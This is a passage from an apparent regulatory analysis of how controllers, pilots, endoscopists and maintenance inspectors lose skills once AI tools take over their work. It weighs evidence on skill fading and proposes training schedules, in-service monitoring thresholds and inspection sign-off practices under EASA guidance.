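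Next, the assessor estimates how often people will still use each skill. An average can hide people who get no practice. Suppose the conflict tool fails once a month, and 20 of a centre's 200 controllers are on duty each time. The average controller is then on duty for a failure once every ten months. But if the controllers on duty are a random selection each time, the chance that a controller meets no failures in a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so about 56 of the 200 would meet none. Others will meet a failure at three in the morning and get no practice from it because there are no conflicts to resolve. The applicant should report how much practice the least-practised controllers will get, as well as the average.

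### How fast pilots lose skills

The third step is to find evidence on how skills fade, most of which concerns pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well. Their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visibility without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

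Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. To see whether the same pattern applied to them, Casner and colleagues tested 16 volunteers, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot but kept the flight director on, a display that shows which control inputs to make. Only two said they ever switched off both. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, but none still practised it.

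The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. However, when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 of 32 with both off. After seeing speed errors on arrival too, the researchers suspected that pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle worked with the autopilot off. A similar misunderstanding contributed to the crash of Asiana 214. A partial failure of automation can therefore be harder to handle than a complete one, and an assessor should list the skills for each separately.

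The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. Without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

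The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. The five who did not check the other altimeters when theirs lagged all strayed from their assigned altitude. In the third fault, every airspeed reading was wrong, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times. The Air France crew were not unusual in finding this kind of failure hard to manage.

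Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument indications in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. An applicant therefore can't assume that a training session on failures will preserve the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

The study showed that these 16 pilots were weak at things they rarely did. The researchers inferred that the skills had decayed, but nobody had tested the pilots when they were well practised. Pilots whose thoughts drifted away from the flight more often also made more navigation errors. Perhaps following the automation's work preserves the skill, or perhaps people who find it hard to concentrate are worse at both monitoring and navigating. The study can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to an applicant who wants to count monitoring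 as practice.

Volunteers may also be more skilled than average. To avoid this problem, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, had an airline assign nearly all of their 57 pilots to the study at random. Each pilot flew a night-time approach without the autopilot or flight director. The long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, and the short-haul first officers had made 16.6. Seven of the 27 captains (26%) strayed outside the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). In groups this small, chance would produce such an uneven split about 7% of the time. The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice as large as the first officers', which is stronger evidence of a difference.

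The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, separated some of these factors. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The experience of an applicant's staff is therefore weak evidence that they will keep their skills.

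This finding is compatible with that of Casner and colleagues, who found hand-flying skills mostly intact but counted only large errors, such as a guidance needle reaching the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues used a tighter limit and also measured small deviations, so the same pilot could pass the first test and show a loss of skill on the second. An assessor first has to decide how much accuracy the task needs, then look for studies that measured performance to that standard.

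All 57 pilots in the first Haslbeck study had four simulator sessions a year, but not every captain stayed within the limits. This may be partly because the captains' last two sessions had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. The number of sessions alone does not show how much practice pilots get at a particular skill, if any.

These studies compare only a few levels of practice, so none of them gives regulators a forgetting curve. They can't show whether eight landings a month would be enough, or how skill declines between the first month and the second year. They are more useful for ranking skills than for setting an exact interval between practice sessions.

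### What is known about controllers

There is much less evidence on air traffic controllers. Controllers surveyed by Hendrikse for her doctoral research at the University of Cape Town reported declining manual skills. She warned on allAfrica that an automation failure can sharply increase controllers' workload just when they no longer have the experience to separate aircraft procedurally, without depending on radar.

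Her article does not give the number of respondents. None of the controllers knew how AI was already being used in their own operations, so they may have had trouble judging whether it had caused any decline in their skills.

People are not very good at rating their own skills. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had rated themselves more highly than they performed. Controllers might also overrate themselves, in which case their skills have declined more than they report. Or they might exaggerate the decline because they dislike the new system. A survey is therefore a good reason to test controllers' skills, but it can't replace the test.

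Experiments on how air traffic controllers' skills fade are hard to find. Metzger and Parasuraman measured how experienced controllers performed when a conflict-detection aid failed, but not how months of using it affected their ability to work without it. For now, an assessor has to reason from studies of pilots. Controllers keep a picture of the traffic, predict what will happen and decide what to do, which is closer to the cognitive skills that pilots lost than to moving a control column. An assessor can therefore reasonably expect controllers' skills to be among the more vulnerable. The comparison is rough, since a pilot tracks one aircraft and a controller may track a dozen or more.

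An air navigation service provider can collect better evidence itself by testing controllers without the tool before introducing it, then testing the same people again later. The first test is cheap compared with the software, but it is easy to forget and impossible to run once the tool is in daily use.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI itself comes from medicine. Endoscopists search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live video, and the doctor decides what to do about them. This would be about Level 1 on EASA's scale.

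In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI tools for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the tools arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

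Because the study was observational, something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the centres began using AI. Busier doctors may have had less time to search. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could explain some of that difference, because a centre with unusually good results in one period will tend to be closer to average in the next, but chance would not explain a fall across the four centres together.

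Osmani's second figure, 1,382, includes colonoscopies with AI. The study's main comparison covered just over 1,400 colonoscopies, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, so about 650 of the 1,382 must have been done without AI. Doctors across the centres were therefore still doing nearly half of the colonoscopies unaided. It would be surprising if experts lost a skill within months while using it that often. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing out growths and searched less actively when it was off. The researchers concluded that AI might have a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which covers both explanations.

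An assessor needs to know whether doctors have lost skill or are searching less carefully, because more practice without AI might restore a lost skill but would not necessarily make someone search harder. A fair test would assign some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, then measure how both groups perform without it.

Other doctors have interpreted the result differently. A commentary in the same journal called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, as Healthcare in Europe (2025) reported. The journal also published replies, including a letter from Levartovsky and Kopylov and another from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The study is evidence of deskilling but does not prove it. For aviation, its main value is as a warning that performance without AI can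 fall within months, even among experts who use a tool that only assists them. Many trials have also found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, so a regulator has to weigh the gain in normal work against the loss when the tool is unavailable.

### What aviation professionals expect

EASA's survey measured opinions rather than actual skill loss, though it is often the first source people cite on deskilling in aviation. EASA shared the questionnaire with its own AI community and advertised it online for three weeks, closing it in January 2024. It published the results in September 2025. Anyone who worked in aviation and either worked with AI or was affected by it could answer, so the 231 valid respondents were self-selected and are not a representative sample of pilots, controllers or engineers. About 81% were men, 78% were senior professionals, and 76% said they worked directly with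 AI-based systems.

The respondents read eight hypothetical cases and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7. Case 07, which is about deskilling, is set in 2035 in a control centre where an AI-based system detects conflicts, resolves them and talks to pilots. Controllers supervise it and train in a simulator every three months. They have to intervene only about once a year, and never in a significant event. Then a cyberattack disables the system during heavy daytime traffic, and the respondent is one of the controllers who must take over.

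In the detailed results, Berlenga reports average scores of 3.52 for comfort, 3.69 for trust and 3.65 for acceptance. The overall score of 3.62 was the lowest of the eight cases. (The summary at the front of the survey report mistakenly gives 3.62 as the comfort score.) The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4 and the answers lean negative, although Berlenga describes the overall score as roughly the middle of the scale. About 53% of respondents were uncomfortable to some degree with their ability to handle the situation, and 32% were comfortable.

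The respondents came from across aviation, so most had to imagine the controller's job as well as the failure. Someone who designs maintenance software has little basis for judging whether quarterly simulator training would keep a controller ready. The scenario also encourages pessimistic answers, because it describes a catastrophic day and a controller who has not worked live traffic for a long time.

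The Digital Executive case involved automation very similar to that in case 07, but respondents gave it an average comfort score of 4.78. It was about having the system as a partner, while case 07 was about respondents' own skills after the system had failed. The two scores are compatible because people can welcome a tool and still doubt that they could manage without it.

Respondents agreed much more about regulation, with 206 of the 231 (89.2%) thinking that the risk of deskilling should be regulated. People who did not accept the situation in case 07 most often asked for regular manual practice, but their suggestions for how much ranged from at least twice a year to half of all working time. A minimum of twice a year would be less often than the simulator sessions already in the scenario.

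If each quarterly simulator session in case 07 lasts three hours, a controller gets 12 hours of practice a year at work that once filled perhaps 1,000. The scenario does not specify whether the one intervention a year is per controller or for the whole centre. If it is for the whole centre and a tenth of the controllers are on duty at the time, each will intervene about once in ten years. The three-month gap between sessions is also close to the four months after which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a significant loss of cognitive skill. An applicant who proposed this schedule would need evidence that it works, although these figures do not prove that the controllers would fail.

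### Ranking the gaps

The last step is to decide which losses matter most. A gap is dangerous when people get little practice at a skill, are likely to lose it and would have no time to recover. Ranking skills only by how fast they fade would put too much effort into those that people can safely look up or relearn.

Air traffic controllers can have very little time to act. Two airliners flying directly towards each other, each at 480 knots, close the distance by 16 nautical miles a minute. If the conflict tool stops when they are 40 miles apart, the controller has a little over two minutes to notice the conflict, choose a manoeuvre and get at least one crew to carry it out before the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other.

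The table shows a first ranking for the AWARE tool in execution mode, assuming that the tool rarely fails and that the controller still talks to the aircraft.

| Skill needed if the tool fails | Practice left in normal work | Evidence on fading | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve several conflicts at once in heavy traffic | Almost none | Pilots' cognitive skills were weak without use | Highest |
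| Spot a conflict without a warning | Almost none if controllers wait for the tool | Pilots as above; endoscopists found fewer growths after AI arrived | Highest |
| Work with only part of the tool running | Rare and unpredictable | Pilots made more speed errors with partial automation | High |
| Choose a manoeuvre for a single conflict | Some, when the controller rejects a proposal | Pilots' cognitive skills, but with more practice left | Medium |
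| Limit the traffic entering the sector | Some, for example during storms | No direct evidence | Medium |
| Give radio instructions and check the reply | Daily | Little reason to expect a loss | Low |

The evidence in the table is all indirect, because none of it comes from controllers who have used such a tool for years. That is a reason to treat the priorities as provisional, but not to lower them. If the applicant has no evidence on how fast an important skill fades, the assessor should assume it fades quickly until the provider's own tests show otherwise.

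The ranking also depends on how people use the tool. In advisory mode, a controller who works out a solution before looking at the proposal practises choosing a manoeuvre dozens of times a day, while one who reads the proposal first may get almost no practice. Before accepting the estimate of remaining practice, an assessor should watch a few ordinary shifts during a trial of the tool and count how often controllers find or resolve a conflict themselves.

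## Setting training, practice and checks in service

Once the assessor has ranked the skills that people may lose, the authority has to write requirements for the most important ones. "Controllers shall maintain their manual skills" is too vague to enforce. A usable requirement must specify what the person must be able to do, in what conditions, how often they practise, who checks them and what happens if they fall short. For the AWARE conflict tool, the standard might be that when the tool stops without warning in heavy traffic, the controller finds and resolves every conflict before any aircraft lose separation. A provider can build training around that standard, and an examiner can tell whether a controller has met it.

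### What EASA expects on training and licences

For the conflict tool, the new skills under Objective ET-07 include judging a proposal before it expires, knowing which mode is active, and recognising traffic whose flight paths the tool predicts poorly. The on-the-job mentoring that EASA expects is hard to arrange for the first users, because nobody has experience of the tool yet. The provider will probably have to train its first mentors during trials.

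Under provision ORG-07, an organisation adapts its training to AI by defining the competencies each group of users needs and changing the syllabus to match. Under ORG-08, an organisation that operates an AI-based system should ensure that its end users' licences and certificates take account of AI.

Organisations can only partly carry out ORG-08. An airline can change its own recurrent training, but it doesn't write the syllabus for a pilot's licence or issue the licence. EASA wants the initial training for each licence to cover AI, which would require changing the licensing rules. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025) lists two current projects that could include such changes, one to modernise pilot licensing and training and one to update the requirements for flight simulators. Both have results due after 2025.

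EASA also wants awareness training for everyone in the chain, including instructors, examiners, inspectors and top management. The training matters for top management because managers decide how many flights a sector takes once the tool has reduced the controller's workload.

### What the existing rules count

The oldest protection against fading skills is a recent-experience rule. To carry passengers, a European airline pilot must have made three take-offs, approaches and landings in the past 90 days, in the aircraft or a full flight simulator. The United States has a similar rule. Neither rule sets a minimum time for flying by hand or covers navigating without the flight management computer, which Casner and colleagues found to be a much weaker skill than hand-flying. The long-haul captains in the first study by Haslbeck and colleagues averaged about ten landings per 90 days, more than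 three times the minimum, but a quarter of them still strayed outside the limits of a licence test.

European air traffic controllers work under a unit competence scheme, which the service provider writes and the national authority approves. A controller's licence carries a unit endorsement for particular sectors or positions, valid for up to three years. The scheme sets minimum working hours and a maximum time away from the job, which cannot exceed 90 days. It also requires refresher training, including training for abnormal and emergency situations, and an assessment before renewal. The provider must also give conversion training if the safety assessment of a new system shows a need for it.

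These rules are binding, but an hour spent watching the AWARE tool work in execution mode would probably count the same as an hour spent separating aircraft. A controller could log 1,000 hours a year while resolving almost no conflicts. The authority can address this without new legislation by approving only schemes that set a separate minimum for unaided practice.

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for longer, because operators of a well-run reactor get almost no practice at emergencies. To keep a licence active, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. This rule, too, counts only hours, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires continuous requalification training and an annual operating test. Many plants train each crew for about one week in every five or six, and few airlines or control centres spend nearly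 that much time on training.

### Evidence-based training

In a traditional airline check, pilots repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres and know roughly what is coming. Since 2020, EU rules have let airlines replace much of this with evidence-based training, whose content comes from accident and operational data. Pilots usually attend two simulator modules a year. In each, an instructor first watches the crew handle a realistic scenario and then trains them in what they did less well.

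Instructors grade pilots on nine competencies, with separate grades for controlling the flight path by hand and through automation. An airline can therefore see manual control getting worse across its fleet even while every pilot still passes. However, the grades are only as reliable as the instructors' judgment, and a pilot who flies accurately by hand may still be poor at keeping track of position.

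AI may soon help instructors grade pilots. In Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, airline training leaders insist that instructors must keep authority over critical assessments, and warn of "cognitive erosion" if people stop using their own judgment. An instructor who only confirms the software's grades could lose the ability to spot a weak pilot, and the airline's evidence on fading skills would become less reliable without anyone noticing.

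### Manual flying policy in the United States

In January 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. In November, it issued a binding rule that added simulator training in manually flown arrivals and departures, slow flight, stall recovery and loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that began the Air France 447 accident. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

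Auditors then looked at whether this was working. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes visits to nine airlines, picked at random from 81. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these limited it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers admitted their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. No airline's initial simulator programme specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. A pilot who conducted checks for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a check, to avoid mistakes.

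Monitoring was no better covered, as only five of 19 simulator training plans mentioned it specifically. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it except by listening to pilots' call-outs. Eight of the nine airlines covered monitoring in their training on crew teamwork, which gave pilots little guidance on dividing their attention between tasks. EASA now proposes "human-AI resource management", modelled on that teamwork training. An authority should make sure it does not replace specific practice at monitoring.

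The main criticism is that the FAA had encouraged more manual flying but had no way of finding out whether it was happening. Its officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. This criticism doesn't depend on the sample of nine airlines, which is too small to describe the whole industry.

The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop metrics for training and evaluating pilots' monitoring, and standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual flying practice. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. It accepted the second recommendation and said the 2013 rule addressed it. The auditors found that the FAA had not shown how it knew the rule provided enough practice, and they left both recommendations open.

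The FAA revised its guidance on monitoring duties in January 2017 and issued another alert on manual flying later that year. Its fullest response, *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123), came in 2022, almost seven years after the audit. The FAA lists the circular as active, but it is not binding. It applies mainly to airlines and training centres that use jets with more than one pilot.

In the circular, the FAA advises airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. Pilots should practise with different parts of the automation on and off, which would help with the partial failures that pilots in Casner's study handled badly. The captain decides when hand flying is safe, considering weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. Airlines should also make sure relief pilots on long flights get time at the controls.

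The FAA warns that the standard hand-flown exercises used in checks may not reveal pilots' true skill, because pilots know them so well. It suggests surprising pilots with tasks such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, with no flight director, automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control.

The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This makes sense for real flights, because a pilot short of hours at the end of the month might fly by hand in bad weather. But without a minimum, some pilots will get almost no practice, and there is not yet enough evidence to justify a particular figure. The best compromise is to set a minimum for simulator practice, let the captain decide when to practise on real flights, and require the airline to measure how much of that live practice takes place.

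### Four ways to keep a skill available

A regulator can accept several arrangements for keeping a skill available, and they suit different skills.

Live practice with the automation off is cheap and realistic. A controller can work light traffic with the tool's proposals hidden while the software keeps checking in the background and warns only if a loss of separation is close. But live practice can't cover some of the most important conditions. According to the Office of Inspector General, airlines require the autopilot in the closely spaced airspace where jets cruise, so pilots can't use live flights to practise the high-altitude manual flying that the Air France 447 crew had never learned. Controllers can't safely practise handling a failure in heavy traffic either. A controller who knows that the software is still checking may also search less carefully for conflicts.

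Simulators can reproduce heavy traffic and any failure their designers have thought of. They are expensive because they take controllers off the roster and need instructors and people to play the pilots. Predictable exercises also teach less than they seem to. The auditors cited a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the way airlines usually present them in training and in less predictable conditions. The study found that what pilots learn in routine training may not carry over well to real flights.

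Rotation means scheduling people to work manually for all or part of a shift. It gives them far more practice than an occasional exercise, but the provider has to keep a manual sector open, with lower capacity and its own procedures. People who switch often may forget which tasks the software is handling. The best experimental support is the 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, but that study measured how well people monitored automation and did not test whether rotation preserves manual skill over months or years.

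A backup system could make the skill unnecessary. EASA describes a design in which a monitor shuts down a malfunctioning AI-based system and a traditional one takes over. This works only if the two do not fail together. In August 2023, a single flight plan caused both the flight-planning system of the British air traffic provider NATS and its backup to fail within 20 seconds. NATS kept flights safe by restricting traffic while its staff entered flight plans by hand, but the disruption was severe.

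Under EASA's Issue 02, a backup can make up for gaps in explaining or assuring the AI, but not for gaps in the ethics-based objectives, which include ET-08 on deskilling. An applicant would have to argue that people no longer need the skill at all, which is convincing only if the backup is independent and does the same job. A more realistic use of a backup is to gain time. If a simple backup keeps aircraft apart for ten minutes while the provider reduces traffic, the controller no longer has to solve everything within two minutes.

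| Option | Cost | Main risk | Evidence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live practice | Low | Errors affect real flights | Pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately, but the studies are observational | Finding and resolving single conflicts in light traffic |
| Simulator | High | People learn the exercise, not the skill | Good for what people rehearse, weaker for surprises | Failures in heavy traffic |
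| Rotation | High if it reduces capacity | Confusion about who is doing what | One laboratory study, on monitoring | Keeping a broad range of skills in use |
| Backup system | High to build and certify | Both systems fail together | Depends on the design | Gaining time to reduce traffic |

For the conflict tool, a sensible authority would ask for both simulator sessions and live practice. It would treat a backup as a way to make the task easier, not as a reason to cancel the training.

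### A schedule for one intervention a year

Suppose a controller spends about 1,000 hours a year in position and has to intervene once a year on average. If interventions occur at random, about 37% of controllers will have none in a given year, so real interventions cannot count as practice. The schedule below would be a reasonable starting point.

| Activity | Frequency | Hours a year | Skills |
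|---|---|---|---|
| Live work in light traffic, with proposals hidden | 30 minutes a week for 44 weeks | 22 | Spotting conflicts and choosing manoeuvres |
| Simulator session | 90 minutes a month for 11 months | 16.5 | Total and partial failures in heavy traffic |
| Refresher day | Once a year | 7 | Changes to the tool and its known errors |

Two of the simulator sessions each year would contain a check. The controller would not know which sessions, what would fail or when.

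The total is 45.5 hours a year per controller, but the live practice takes place during normal work, so each controller is off the roster for 23.5 hours. For a centre with 200 controllers, that is 4,700 hours a year. If a full-time controller works 1,600 hours a year, the centre needs about three more controllers, an increase of 1.5%, plus instructors and simulator staff. The quarterly sessions in EASA's survey scenario, at three hours each, would take each controller off the roster for 12 hours a year, about half as long.

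The choice of monthly sessions is partly a guess. Pilots in the 1971 study had lost cognitive skills after four months, and the 90-day limit on absence suggests that regulators already worry about three-month gaps. But nobody has shown that monthly sessions are frequent enough for controllers, or that they need to be that frequent.

The provider could find out which schedule works better by randomly assigning half its controllers to 90 minutes of practice a month and the other half to three hours every two months, then comparing their results after a year. Both groups would get the same total practice. If 95 of 100 controllers met the standard in one group and 85 of 100 in the other, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Few regulators would object to either schedule, and the result would be useful to other providers.

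Staff returning from an absence need extra practice. The FAA advises airlines to plan how pilots will regain manual skills after short and long absences. Similarly, a controller back from a month's leave could take a simulator session before using execution mode again. New recruits should work without the tool until they meet the same standard as controllers who trained before it was introduced.

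### What monitoring in service can reveal

After approval, the authority needs to know whether the training works. Under objective ORG-03, EASA expects organisations to continuously assess the safety of the AI-based system, using operational data and in-service events to find and correct worsening trends. Applicants prepare for this under SA-03 by setting target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that would show whether the design assumptions still hold.

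CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA thought it might certify early in 2026 an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft, with continuous safety assessment once the system was in service. EASA told Halldale that the draft specifications, NPA 2025-07, would also require organisations to define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

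A developer could satisfy much of this by tracking only the software, such as how often it misses a conflict. But if the safety assessment assumes that controllers catch 98% of the tool's errors, that design assumption needs a threshold too. EASA's questions for Asia-Pacific authorities include misuse among the things that someone must detect after deployment, and the gradual loss of a human check should count as part of that.

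Airlines and service providers already have several sources of data:

- Flight data monitoring uses recorded data to find unusual events and trends. European airlines must do it for large aeroplanes, while the American equivalent is voluntary. It can show how early pilots engage the autopilot and how accurately they fly without it, but not what they were thinking.
- In observed line operations, a trained observer sits in the cockpit or control room during normal work. The observer can see whether people check a proposal before accepting it, though people may be more careful with someone watching.
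- Occurrence reports describe events that people noticed and chose, or had, to report. They can explain why something happened. They are poor at revealing over-reliance, since someone who never noticed the tool's error will not report it.

People will only cooperate if they trust how the organisation uses the data. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that operational data from pilots needs protection from punitive and commercial use. The provider can respect this by using anonymised data to monitor groups, and by making decisions about individuals only from simulator checks, where people know they are being assessed.

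### Why low incident counts prove little

A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a provider's controllers are still skilled if their conflict tool rarely stops, because they have seldom had to work without it. Suppose the tool stops once a month, and none of the 12 stoppages in a year leads to a loss of separation. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of losing separation in a stoppage is below about 22%. If the tool stops once a year and three years pass without an incident, the chance could still be as high as 63%.

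Some of those stoppages will also have happened at night, when there were few aircraft to separate. When incidents do occur, there are usually too few to show a trend. If a centre normally has four losses of separation a year and investigates when it reaches eight, it will miss a true doubling of the rate in about 45% of years.

### Signals and thresholds

Events that happen often enough to count give better signals. Fading skill would make work slower or less accurate when the tool is off. Pilots' speed and height might vary more on hand-flown approaches. Controllers might have more late conflict warnings during live practice, or find a conflict with little time left in more simulator sessions. Starting to avoid manual work, by engaging the autopilot earlier or asking to skip practice, is also a warning sign, although a new procedure or heavier traffic could explain it.

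Controllers who are becoming dependent on the tool might accept its proposals faster and look less often at the display of nearby aircraft while it is on. They might also ask for traffic restrictions as soon as it stops, even in conditions they used to manage. Faster acceptance alone is weak evidence of dependence, because experienced controllers may have become quicker at checking proposals.

The strongest evidence on human checking is how controllers handled the tool's real mistakes. One controller may see an error only about every 17 hours, but 20 controllers will see more than one an hour between them. The provider can replay recorded traffic to find the wrong proposals, including those that caused no harm, then count how many the controllers rejected in time. Within a few months, the provider could have more data on human checking than any trial before approval could supply.

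The provider and the authority should agree on thresholds before the tool enters service. At the centre with 200 controllers, two checks each a year make about 100 checks a quarter. If the safety assessment assumes that 5% of controllers will fall short, five misses a quarter are normal. A threshold of ten would produce a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. It would catch a doubling of the miss rate in slightly more than half of quarters, and a tripling in about 94%. A rise of either size that lasted a year would very probably be caught.

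A controller who fails one check should be retrained and checked again before using execution mode, but the failure should not automatically threaten their licence. If the whole group crosses the threshold, the cause is more likely to be the schedule or the tool, and the provider should increase practice for everyone. The provider should also run extra checks after a software update that changes how the tool behaves. Halldale reports that EASA's draft does not allow certified systems to keep learning in operation, so the model changes only through controlled updates and the provider knows when to test.

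Agreeing on the consequences in advance also helps authorities that are short of experts. In its safety plan addendum, EASA notes that some European states struggle to recruit and keep inspectors. An inspector with no experience of AI can still see that a centre had 12 misses against a limit of 10 and require the agreed response.

Returning to manual work is the hardest response to carry out safely. If controllers have lost the skill, switching off the tool in normal traffic would cause the emergency that the threshold was meant to prevent. The provider should first cut the number of flights and add staff, then move the tool from execution to advisory mode, and return to unaided work only in light traffic. Before approving the tool, the authority should ask to see that plan, including how many flights the centre could handle on the first day.

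## AI in aircraft inspection and the work of maintenance staff

Maintenance staff have more time than air traffic controllers to check a machine's work, because an aircraft in a hangar can wait, but they get much less feedback on how well they checked it. A controller usually finds out within minutes whether a conflict-detection tool has missed something, while an inspector who misses a crack in an aircraft may not find out for years.

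In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA describes two maintenance systems that raise this problem. One checks images of an aircraft's structure for damage. The other predicts where corrosion is likely, which helps a company decide when to inspect.

### Who signs for an inspection today

Inspectors use non-destructive testing (NDT), including X-rays, ultrasound and thermography, to look for hidden damage. In thermography, the inspector typically warms a part and photographs it with an infrared camera. Damaged areas hold and conduct heat differently, so water trapped inside a honeycomb panel shows up as a patch in the image.

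In the EU, an airworthiness management organisation decides which inspections each aircraft needs and when, and an approved maintenance organisation carries them out. EASA's *Release to service of NDT tasks by Part-145 or Part-CAO organisations* explains that a non-destructive testing (NDT) inspector performs the test and signs the work order, and licensed certifying staff then release the aircraft. Their release may also cover related work, such as removing and refitting panels to reach the inspection area. At a specialist NDT company, a qualified inspector can perform the test and release it, but cannot release the whole aircraft.

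The certifying engineer doesn't have to read the image again, so a great deal depends on one inspector's reading. Under the UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, the British version of an EU rule, certifying staff issue the release once someone has verified that the company did all the ordered work properly and that there are no known non-compliances that endanger flight safety. If the inspector missed a crack, nobody knows about it, and the engineer can follow the rule correctly and still release a cracked aircraft.

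In February 2018, a fan blade broke on a United Airlines Boeing 777 on its way to Honolulu, but the aircraft landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an inspector had seen a sign of the crack in a thermal image in 2015 but had attributed it to the paint. Pratt & Whitney, the engine's manufacturer, still classed the technique as new and emerging, so it had no formal training programme or certification for the inspectors who read the images. No AI was involved, but a company could easily make the same mistake by treating an AI tool as too new for formal training.

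### What changes when software reads the image first

In EASA's example, a portable thermographic device marks suspicious areas and classifies the damage by type and severity. The inspector decides whether the structure is sound, has damage within the permitted limits, or needs a closer inspection or repair. Because the inspector still signs off the inspection, EASA puts the system at Level 1B. EASA expects the device to make inspections more consistent, because a lot of maintenance happens at night and people's attention varies over the day. The device could also display earlier repairs and the damage limits for that spot, which inspectors now have to look up.

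The inspector also gets the new task of making sure the software suits the job. EASA would limit each configuration to the type of structure it was trained for. Software that recognises separating layers in carbon fibre may be useless for finding water in a honeycomb panel. The certifying engineer still signs as before, but the signature now depends on the inspector having used the right configuration and software version, so the work order should record both.

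EASA compares training the software to calibrating non-destructive testing equipment, which companies already do on test pieces with artificial defects. It suggests that the user train the model on a data set defined by the aircraft manufacturer and then show that it classifies all the standard samples correctly. The comparison is limited because a model can do well on samples it was trained on and still fail on new ones. A fair test needs separate samples, as EASA requires elsewhere in the same paper, and some should show real damage from aircraft in service.

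EASA expects Level 1 systems to fit the existing maintenance rules. At Level 2, a person would still have to close each task with a signature, which may limit what the system can do. Level 3 would reverse the basic principle that an aircraft returns to service when a person declares it fit. Instead, the aircraft would stay in service until a system found a reason to withdraw it. EASA expects this change to need a lot of international cooperation, because more than a hundred countries register aircraft and have a say in their maintenance.

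### Why people miss rare defects

Most inspection images show no damage, and this makes people worse at finding the damage that is there. The luggage experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner is one of many with this result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% across a wide range of tasks. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

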